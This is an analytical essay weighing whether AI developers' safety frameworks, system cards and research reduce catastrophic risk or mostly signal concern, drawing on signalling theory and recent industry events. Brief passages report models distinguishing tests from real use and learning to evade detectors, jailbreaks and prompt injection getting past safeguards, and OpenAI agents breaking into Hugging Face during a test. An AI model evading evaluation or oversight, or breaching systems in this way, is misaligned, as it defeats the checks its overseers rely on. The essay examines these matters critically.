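# Does AI companies' safety research reduce catastrophic risk, or mainly signal concern?

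## What the dispute is about and what would count as evidence

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They publish research papers and test results on the dangers of their products, and policies on when they would hold a model back. The companies say this work lowers catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. Critics reply that it mostly protects the companies' reputations, and some think it adds to the danger. For any single paper, test report or policy, the question is whether publishing it makes anyone safer.

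The companies do not share one definition of catastrophe, which complicates the answer. Even OpenAI has two policies on severe risk, and it notes in one of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that the other may define catastrophic risk differently.

### What the companies publish

A safety publication is any public document in which a developer reports or promises safety work. Research papers are the most familiar kind, and many concern misalignment, which is when a model pursues ends or uses means that its developer did not intend. A system card is released with a new model and describes how the company tested it and which safeguards it added to make harm less likely, such as filters on dangerous requests, monitoring, restricted access or better security. Some developers also write risk reports, and a few refer to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that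 a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Safety frameworks are policies in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI developers, which have products to sell. Third-party evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute test some models and safeguards, but they depend on the developers for access.

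Publication is no longer always voluntary. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its second policy to explain how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. When the law requires a document, its existence is little evidence of the company's motives, so the evidence has to come from what the document contains and whether anyone acts on it.

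### How a framework works

METR proposed the idea of a frontier AI safety policy in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the policies state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

A developer usually tests a model for a dangerous ability and compares the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. It adds the safeguards, and then someone decides whether to go ahead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. The company may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it must do the same during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to *Updating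 our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took this route. On 18 August, the company reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). After more tests, it concluded that the model did (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The framework then required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the model two days later with what it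 called significantly strengthened protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). Axios reported that the safeguards might wrongly slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

A test result triggered a rule and something changed, but it is harder to say whether the framework made anyone safer. OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it and judged which safeguards were enough. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company afraid of lawsuits might well have restricted a model with those abilities even if it had never published a framework.

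### Why the effect is hard to measure

No AI catastrophe has occurred, so researchers cannot compare careful and careless developers by counting catastrophes, as aviation regulators can count crashes. The count is zero for both. A few years without a catastrophe are also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the true chance of catastrophe were 5% a year, the probability of four years without one would be about 81%. If the true chance were 0.1% a year, the probability would be 99.6%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower risk over the higher one by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, though the two differ fiftyfold.

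Judging whether a paper or framework reduced risk also requires estimating what would have happened without it. Developers build this kind of comparison into their own thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. Researchers can at least approximate that comparison with an experiment, by giving some novices the model and others only the older tools. They can't run a similar experiment to find out what 2026 would have been like without safety frameworks.

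Developers also hold most of the relevant data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a synthesis of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, with nominees from over 30 countries on its advisory panel. It points out that developers know which safety problems arose in training and how models did on internal tests, and that they leave much of this unpublished. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property and security. The gap is widest for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Leading companies run systems in-house that are more capable than anything outsiders can examine, and a system card published on launch day comes after the period when an internal accident could have happened.

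The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from tests, attacks and smaller incidents, and the methods for gathering it are poor. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a good result may show only how the model acts in tests. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reached a similar view after gathering nearly 200 researchers and officials in July 2026. Its write-up, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes detectors that models learn to evade and evaluations run with a fraction of the computing power of real deployment.

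### From a finding to lower risk

No direct measurement is available, so it makes sense to break the claim into steps. People who plan charitable or policy work use the term "theory of change" for the steps by which an activity should bring about its intended result. The steps for company safety research are listed below, and there is less evidence for the later ones.

1. Somebody makes a finding that bears on a real danger. Here the evidence can be good, because other researchers can read the paper, attack the method and repeat the experiment. In practice few can afford to repeat work on models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and formal review is patchy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety cases, includes an illustrative list of research on safety cases for alignment, none of which had gone through formal peer review.

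2. A developer adopts the finding. System cards, product documentation and the accounts of staff can show this, though often they do not. Some researchers, for example, have devised ways for AI systems to help human raters judge answers to complex tasks. How far developers use these methods to train their most advanced models is, Bengio and colleagues note, not publicly known.

3. Adoption changes something that would not have changed anyway. The evidence is circumstantial: what managers had planned before, whether the law or large customers already demanded the same thing, and whether a rival without the finding did it too.

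4. The change works. Outsiders can test this by trying to break the safeguard. In an update of November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report* series, cited developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text crafted to get round its safeguards. Success rates had fallen over time, yet an attacker with ten tries still got through about half the time.

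5. Total risk falls. A gain in one place can disappear in another. If one company blocks help with hacking, an attacker may turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards are easy to strip out. At the end of 2025 the best of these trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. Evidence on this point would have to cover the whole field, and almost nobody has it.

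Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Say that a company's researchers publish a method for spotting users who split an attack into innocent-looking requests. Give it a 0.5 chance of being relevant to a real danger, a 0.4 chance that developers adopt it if it is relevant, and a 0.5 chance that they would not have done the same thing anyway. Suppose that, when all of that holds, the method removes 0.2 of the risk from this kind of attack. Then:

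0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02

On average, the paper reduces that risk by 2%. If such attacks made up a quarter of all catastrophic risk, total catastrophic risk would fall by 0.5%, not counting any harm the work does elsewhere.

A low value for any one of the four figures makes the product low. If the chance of adoption falls from 0.4 to 0.04, the 2% becomes 0.2%. A perfect method, one that removes all of the risk when developers use it, raises the result only to 10%, because the doubts about relevance, adoption and the counterfactual remain. Modest disagreements also compound. Someone who halves each of the four figures gets 0.125%, a sixteenth of the original estimate. Two reasonable people who differ a little on each figure can therefore disagree about whether the same paper is valuable or close to worthless.

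The 2% is an average over very unequal outcomes. On these figures, the paper has a nine in ten chance of achieving nothing and a one in ten chance of removing a fifth of the risk. A small average is therefore no argument against the work as a whole, since a company publishes many papers and a few may account for most of the value. The steps in the calculation also depend on one another. Developers readily adopt safeguards that are cheap and convenient, but for the same reason they would probably have built them anyway, so high adoption does not by itself prove impact.

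### What the international assessment concluded

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official assessment of the evidence. Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed drafts, but the independent writers had full discretion over the text. Bengio and colleagues call safety frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies now use, but judge their effectiveness uncertain. Most frameworks are recent, little information about compliance is public, and no standard external audit exists. Frameworks also typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power. When a developer decides before a release that the remaining risk is acceptable, others have no established way to validate that decision.

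Bengio and colleagues are somewhat more positive about safeguards. Attacks have become harder, and several imperfect defences in layers protect better than any one of them. But users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and there is limited evidence on how safeguards perform across real-world uses. The November 2025 update attributed part of the uncertainty to a lack of shared metrics. It also cited research showing that even leading firms with formal frameworks often lack systems for connecting incidents to their safety documentation. This gap is striking because incidents are about the only feedback a developer gets from outside its own tests.

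Nobody has shown how well frameworks and safeguards work, but that does not mean they fail. The missing evidence counts more against the companies than against their critics, because the companies hold much of the data that could settle the question.

The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and concern has since grown. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. A United Nations scientific panel co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio considered the incident in September. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel left open whether safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

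### When safety and reputation pull apart

Safety research can both reduce risk and improve a company's reputation, so evidence that it does one is not evidence against the other. A carmaker can make its cars safer and then sell more of them by advertising their crash-test scores. Similarly, an AI developer can fix a real flaw and improve its reputation by publishing the fix. Proof that executives wanted good publicity, or that they were sincere, would not show whether the fix worked.

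Critics use "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for work that a company presents as a contribution to safety but that does little for safety. Hardly anyone thinks that all company research is safetywashing, or that none is. The useful question is how much of the research gets through the five steps above, and how much produces only publicity.

The most telling evidence comes from cases where safety conflicts with reputation or revenue. A company that cared only about its image would also publish a flattering test result, so publishing one reveals little about its motives. Delaying a profitable model while a rival ships, or reporting a failure that no outsider would have discovered, is better evidence of commitment. Such acts can be costly signals, meaning that an uncommitted company would lose too much by imitating them. Dropping a safety rule as soon as it becomes expensive is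 equally strong evidence that the company had little commitment to it.

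## The case that company safety work reduces risk

Few defenders of company safety research claim that it can make AI safe by itself. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that he expects such policies to make the world somewhat safer than it would otherwise be, but that he never expected them to bring the risk down to a very low level on their own.

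That modest claim depends on how the danger changes with effort. Karnofsky thinks incremental improvements count. He rejects the view that disaster is almost assured unless developers do dramatically better than any of them is on course to do. If that view is right, small improvements would achieve almost nothing.

Company work might bring such improvements in six main ways. Each depends on its own assumption, so one can fail while the others hold. A separate argument follows about what a few careful people can do inside a less careful company.

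### Access to the most capable models

Anthropic has argued since its early days that the most important safety research requires the most capable models. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this as a major reason for the company's existence. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. These methods include Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow, since a fix for today's model may fail on the next. Anthropic also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could prove it.

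The developer trains the model, its researchers find a fault and test a fix, and its engineers build the fix into the product. Anthropic put some weight on the last step, and wanted an organisation that knew how to get new research into real systems quickly.

However, this argument shows only that safety researchers need access to large models, not that they must work for the companies that build them. Developers could give outsiders the same access, or outsiders could use the best open-weight models. The argument therefore holds only if developers are unwilling to share enough access and open-weight models are too far behind to substitute. It would look weak if outside researchers made most of the important discoveries on modest budgets, or if company researchers worked mainly on small or old models.

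Anthropic admitted that safety-motivated research might also speed up the release of dangerous technology. The company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

OpenAI has long made a related argument for releasing models, which it calls "iterative deployment". A company releases a model of limited ability, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes what goes wrong, and then releases a stronger one. Users find faults that internal tests would have missed, and governments and the public get time to adjust. This works only if early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones for developers to learn from them. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* relies on the similar assumption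 that general abilities will not increase suddenly while the inputs to AI development grow gradually.

Anthropic's 2023 essay gives a good reason to doubt this, which is that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A serious accident inside a company, before any customer had used the model, would also count against iterative deployment, because the lessons were supposed to come from public use. OpenAI now has separate protections for the stages before public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out isolated environments for research, then alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, then protections for release.

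### The alignment tax

A developer may accept a finding but not want to act on it because of the "alignment tax", the performance, money or time given up to make a model safe. Research that lowers this tax can lead companies to act differently even if their view of the danger stays the same.

In a hypothetical case, ten developers will accept different increases in running costs for the sake of safety: 1% for the first, 2% for the second, and so on up to 10%. If a safeguard adds 8%, three of them adopt it. If researchers then reduce the added cost to 2%, nine adopt it, even though the six newcomers care no more about safety than before.

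Safety research can also improve products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models more useful and therefore more profitable. People in the field have argued ever since about whether it was safety research, and Anthropic thinks it was. Later safety methods built on it, and a method that improves products gives developers a reason to invest in similar work.

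Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to frameworks. He wants "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", and says this is not because he values business goals for their own sake. When a safeguard is burdensome and achieves little, the people who have to install it tend to follow its wording and ignore its purpose. It also takes up safety staff's time and can turn everyone else against safety work in general.

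This route depends on whether the most important safeguards can be cheap. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it reported reasonable costs for the ASL-3 protections it switched on in May 2025, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It warned that costs might not stay reasonable for stronger models, and it cited a RAND report that judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Some costs are already substantial. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If developers adopted the cheap protections but omitted the expensive ones against the worst dangers, this route would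 reduce risk very little.

### Methods that rivals can copy

A safety method kept inside one company protects only that company's models. Once the company publishes it, every rival can use it, and reading a paper takes far less work than making the discovery. In 2023 Anthropic planned to find safe ways to train powerful systems and to spread them, while generally not publishing its research on making models more capable. If rivals see only the safety research, publishing it makes the field safer without speeding up progress on capabilities.

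OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked for something similar in security after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. He wanted AI labs, security vendors and others to share validated findings and fixes so that one organisation's discovery can protect the rest, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

But safety work can help rivals only if they want to use it. The software designer Andy Matuschak found no discussion of this in the 2023 essay. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, he asked whether other labs would "pay any attention" if the company published safety work.

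A rival can read published safety research for free, but it would still have to do a lot of work itself to put that research into practice. Anthropic, for example, defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, with classifiers that screen both requests and answers. The classifiers came out of research, but Karnofsky describes much further work across the company. According to him, staff had to build the classifiers into production systems, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who should get exemptions, and make sure that partners offering the model on other platforms ran the same classifiers.

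The third route therefore depends on someone at the rival company having both the interest and the authority to put the published methods into use. Evidence that rivals ignored the methods, or had already built equivalents when the papers came out, would count against it.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that one company's safety work can encourage a "race to the top", in which companies have a reason to improve their safeguards instead of cutting them to keep up with one another. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2024) already included this idea, with the main goal of turning general ideas about safety into practical guidelines and showing that they could work as standards. Once one company has shown that a safeguard is feasible, its rivals can't easily call it impossible. Customers, recruits and journalists can ask why those rivals don't have it, and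 managers may match it to avoid looking worse.

Anthropic claims some success in influencing other companies, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced them, because Karnofsky and METR were promoting such frameworks at the same time, and the companies may have been responding to that instead.

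Karnofsky has also changed his mind about how the race works. He used to think that companies would compete over the text of their frameworks, and that better text would lead to better behaviour. He now expects a number of companies to adopt frameworks, a few of them to do good work because they have committed employees, and the rest to match whatever parts of that work outsiders can see. He is therefore relying on good risk reports to embarrass companies that publish bad ones, and it doesn't trouble him much that Anthropic's new policy requires these reports without ensuring that they are any good.

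For that to happen, outsiders have to be able to tell the difference and care about it. I also expect the visible parts of safety work to be the easiest to imitate. A rival can publish a risk report as long as Anthropic's while learning much less about its own models.

A company that gets too far ahead of its rivals on safety may also fall behind them commercially. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman raised this problem in OpenAI's November 2026 essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. OpenAI also said that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models that September had a "real competitive cost". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its call for shared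 standards so that more cautious developers do not lose out, which suggests that OpenAI does not fully trust the race to the top.

Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Anthropic therefore applies some of its commitments only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The clearest evidence against this route would be one leading company loosening a rule and its rivals citing that change to loosen theirs.

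### Deciding before the pressure arrives

An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain safeguards in place before developing or deploying the model further. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds have this form.

Responsible scaling policies can appeal to people who disagree about timing. *The current state of RSPs*, a reference post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to them. An executive who expects no dangerous model for ten years gives up little by promising strong safeguards if one appears. If it arrives after three years, the promise is already public and preparations should have begun. Karnofsky made a similar point in an earlier essay, *We're Not Ready*, which a reader quotes in the LessWrong comments on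 *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was excited about such policies partly because he thought people who did not share his estimates of the risk should support them too.

This argument has a strong and a weak version, which people often conflate. In the strong version, the promise is binding, and the company stops if the safeguards are not ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe Anthropic's old policy as a commitment to pause, which the third version dropped. In the weak version, the promise is a public target, and the company hurries to meet it because missing it would be embarrassing.

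Karnofsky defends the weak version and says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's original proposal even allowed a company to continue if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high, had exhausted other ways of preventing it, and disclosed that its own work was no longer safe.

He thinks the weak version has worked at least once. Anthropic's researchers prioritized the jailbreak classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to, and he believes the company would not otherwise have become so hard to jailbreak on the topics the classifiers cover. He helped run the policy, so he is not a neutral witness, although he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

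The same policy worked badly when its targets were out of reach. People generally took its higher levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of needing that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something similarly damaging. Declaring that a model had reached those levels could therefore have done the company great damage, which gave the people running the tests a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to reach that conclusion, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

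He concludes that companies should set ambitious but achievable targets. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of non-binding goals and has promised to grade its progress in public. OpenAI has proposed a firmer and earlier condition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

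Both versions need a test that can show when the condition has been met. They would lose most of their value if test results kept landing just below the threshold, or if companies rewrote the rules whenever the rules began to cost them money.

### Evidence for governments

Safety research might be useful even if it never produces a working safeguard. In 2023 Anthropic grouped possible futures into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but enough work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. The company's role in the pessimistic scenario would be to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous development. A technique's failure would then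 be an important result. Governments might find the warning credible, since a company that publishes evidence against its own product seems to be acting against its commercial interest.

Company practice can influence the law. Karnofsky and METR hoped that voluntary frameworks would serve as a testbed for regulation, because lawmakers find it easier to require what developers already do. Anthropic says the principles behind these frameworks helped inform early AI policy, citing the California law, a similar one in New York and the European Union's code of practice. But Karnofsky says regulation has not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

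Anthropic has found it harder than it hoped to warn others convincingly about the risk from its models. They now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with real participants could provide better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". More than nine months after Anthropic switched on its stronger protections, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time unable to show that their models are safe or to convince anyone else that they are dangerous.

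Executives have still kept asking for government action. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants state and federal measures to limit how fast frontier AI advances so that safety measures can keep up. Company research can reduce risk this way only if officials believe the companies and can act in time. The argument would be weaker if officials repeatedly ignored clear warnings, or if laws came only after an accident and drew nothing from the research.

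### A few careful people in a less careful company

Most of these routes work better at a company that wants to be careful. If a company makes an if-then promise only to look good, Karnofsky expects the promise to have little or no effect and the company to abandon it once it clearly begins to hurt the business. But he thinks a framework's effect comes mostly from some people inside the company taking it seriously, and that outside pressure may lead even indifferent leaders to hire such people.

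A few employees who understand the danger can reduce risk even if their company is going to build a dangerous model regardless of objections. They can adopt a published method from another company that takes few resources to use, or notice a worrying test result that a busy colleague would have missed. They probably have the most influence over small decisions, which executives don't have time to contest. At Anthropic, when staff considered changing how the filters worked or granting an exemption, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update to its public safeguards report. Outsiders could hardly have raised that objection, because they wouldn't have known about the proposal.

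The argument assumes that these employees do more good than harm. They may also help the company build better products, and their presence lets it tell customers and officials that it takes safety seriously. Matuschak complained that Anthropic's essay did not discuss the incentives facing its founders, funders and employees, which he thought would push strongly towards speed. Leaders who do not care about the risk would presumably resist those incentives even less. If the safety staff lost every argument about anything expensive and never said so in public, the company would gain an unearned reputation for caution.

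## The case that it is mainly reputation management

A company can gain an unearned reputation for caution without anyone lying. Its researchers publish good papers, its managers decide what to release on commercial grounds, and outsiders assume that the papers influenced the decisions. Critics think this is roughly what happens at frontier developers. Most of them accept that the research is real but argue that it reliably produces only good publicity.

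### From greenwashing to safetywashing

Companies in other industries faced this complaint before AI companies did. Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, when the hotels were also saving money on laundry. Critics of technology companies later used "ethics washing" to describe AI principles and ethics boards that changed little about the products.

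The term "safetywashing" spread through the 2022 LessWrong forum post *Safetywashing*, although one commenter remembered hearing it often among people who worked on AI ethics in 2018. *Safetywashing* begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements that feature it. The author traced these claims to a book hostile to Chevron and warned that they might be misleading, but confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. The post's AI example is a company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As AI safety attracts more money and attention, the author expected more people to exaggerate how much their projects help.

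The author also thought the hotel notices probably do the environment a little good, and that some of the people who put them up really care. Safetywashing can therefore describe work that has some value, if the company makes it look much more valuable than it is.

Critics have described several ways a company can use safety work to manage its reputation. It can choose whichever approach to safety suits its business. It can use the word "safety" for problems it knows how to handle, such as offensive answers, and let people assume that it is dealing with catastrophic risk too. It can portray more extreme worries as crazy. It can also set up a safety team, show it off to journalists and give it little power. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling highly intelligent AI, made a complaint of this last kind when he resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he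 had concluded that management did not intend to give his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

Safetywashing is harder to identify than greenwashing. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers disagree about which kinds of work would prevent an AI catastrophe. A developer that trains its chatbot not to produce hateful answers may sincerely see this as practice for controlling a more dangerous model. A critic who calls that work safetywashing may simply prefer a different research programme, and a fair test of the company's motives can't depend on that preference.

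### What a company stands to gain

A reputation for safety could help a company in at least four ways. Researchers who can work anywhere may refuse to join a company they consider reckless. Business customers want a supplier that will not embarrass them, and investors want a company that will not face ruinous lawsuits. Governments may regulate an industry more lightly if it seems to be regulating itself.

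The evidence for the effect on consumers is mixed. In Stanford GSB (2019), a researcher who studies such programmes mentions findings that consumers respond to price and do not care much about corporate responsibility.

The evidence about regulation is better. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured their demand for stricter rules. Relatively modest programmes reduced that demand in all three groups, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

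Twelve AI companies, including most of the best-known developers, had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, so the industry may be close to meeting that condition. If officials react as they did in the experiments, even weak frameworks could delay stronger laws. But the experiments concerned pollution, which is an imperfect comparison with AI. California and the European Union have passed laws despite the voluntary frameworks, and some AI executives now ask for limits on their own industry.

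Undeserved credit can also weaken a company's incentive to improve. A company that already has the approval of customers and officials gains less by paying for the safeguards that would justify that approval.

### When a safety claim is informative

Economists have a theory for judging claims like these. Employers cannot directly see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be excellent. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, proposed that education could help employers distinguish more productive applicants from less productive ones. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, people who spend many years in school may be showing that they are already productive, even if school does not make them more so. This works if less productive people find studying so much harder that the higher wage isn't worth the effort.

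The same reasoning applies to AI companies. Call a company "committed" if it would give up money to reduce catastrophic risk even when nobody was watching. An action separates committed companies from the rest only if:

cost to a committed company < benefit of being believed < cost to an uncommitted company

Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $100 million to an AI company, and delaying a model by two months would lose it $150 million in sales. A company committed to safety values the extra testing at $90 million because it wants to prevent an accident. It would gain $40 million overall by delaying, so it delays. An uncommitted company sees no value in the testing and would lose $50 million overall, so it releases the model on time. Observers can tell the two apart by whether they delay. A safety report that costs $2 million to write would not distinguish them, because both would publish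 it for the sake of their reputation.

The theory also predicts that signals become less informative as the reward for sending them grows. If a reputation for caution becomes worth $200 million, perhaps because the company is about to sell shares or legislators are drafting a bill, the uncommitted company will delay too. Observers then can't infer either company's motives from the delay, but both models get two more months of testing, which may be what matters for safety.

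*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how ratings agencies measure greenwashing, draws the same distinction between environmental pledges, which a company's communications team can write, and actions such as shutting down a coal boiler, which it can't take. For AI, the comparable question is how easily a company could send the signal without taking the action behind it, which *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls "fakeability".

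Cheap talk is communication that costs the sender nothing. It can still carry information when the sender and the listener want similar things. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic result that cheap talk becomes less informative, and eventually meaningless, as their interests diverge. It also cites later work by Sobel in which a sender who will need to be believed again has a reason to be more honest now. AI companies publish repeatedly to the same officials and researchers, so they have some reason to protect their credibility. That reason is weaker when outsiders cannot discover that a statement was false.

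### How much a report or a delay should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose that an observer begins with a 50% belief that a company is committed, and that 95% of committed companies and 80% of uncommitted ones would publish a safety report. Once the company publishes, the observer's belief should be:

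(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

The table compares this with a costly delay that 40% of committed companies and 5% of uncommitted ones would accept.

| Action | Committed companies that would do it | Uncommitted companies that would do it | Belief if the company does it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Accept a costly delay | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

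The report raises the observer's belief by only four percentage points, but its absence would lower it by thirty. Routine safety documents are therefore most informative when a company fails to produce them. Delays, by contrast, are most informative when they happen. Even most committed companies in the example would not delay a model, so releasing one on time is only mild evidence against a company.

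About twelve reports would be as strong evidence as one delay if the reports were independent of each other, but they rarely are. A company with a policy of publishing reports usually publishes one for every model, so the twelfth adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

Critics and defenders can disagree about the percentages. Someone who thinks only 30% of uncommitted companies would publish a detailed, unflattering report should find one much more convincing, and would become 76% confident that the company is committed.

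### Costly signals from OpenAI and Anthropic

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the theory to AI. It defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will be penalized if it backs down or breaks its promise, and distinguished four kinds. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It accepts sunk costs when it spends money at the start, for example on test facilities, and installment costs when it commits to ongoing payments, for example for sustained verification of its systems. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the company can recover them over time, as with investment in models whose workings are easier to understand.

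Safety frameworks take little effort to write, so their value as signals depends on how much a company would suffer for breaking them. A company is not really bound by its framework if it can rewrite an inconvenient promise before breaking it and lose few customers or staff as a result.

CSET also compared OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading safety-minded developers of the time. OpenAI had published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers interested in the model's risks found it useful, but it did less to convince people that OpenAI was committed to safety, because the company's release of ChatGPT four months earlier had led other technology companies to hurry to catch up. Google, for example, had created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. *Decoding Intentions* contrasted the ChatGPT release with Anthropic's early decision to hold Claude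 back, and treated the lost revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment more credible.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so her praise of a rival over OpenAI was awkward for the company.

However, the case for Anthropic has two weaknesses. First, a delay is stronger evidence of a company's motives when its managers expected to lose more money by waiting, and before ChatGPT nobody knew how much money a chatbot could make. Even OpenAI had intended ChatGPT to be a low-key research preview, so Anthropic may have given up much more than it expected to. Second, most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's reasons for waiting comes from Anthropic. The delay is still better evidence than a published principle, but it probably deserves less weight than the 89% in the example.

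Good signals would help competitors, as well as critics, judge which companies are careful. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, argues that developers will cut fewer corners if they know their competitors are being careful. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, he says this kind of signalling is not obviously impossible but is difficult, partly because the same AI system has harmless and harmful uses.

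### How companies write about safety

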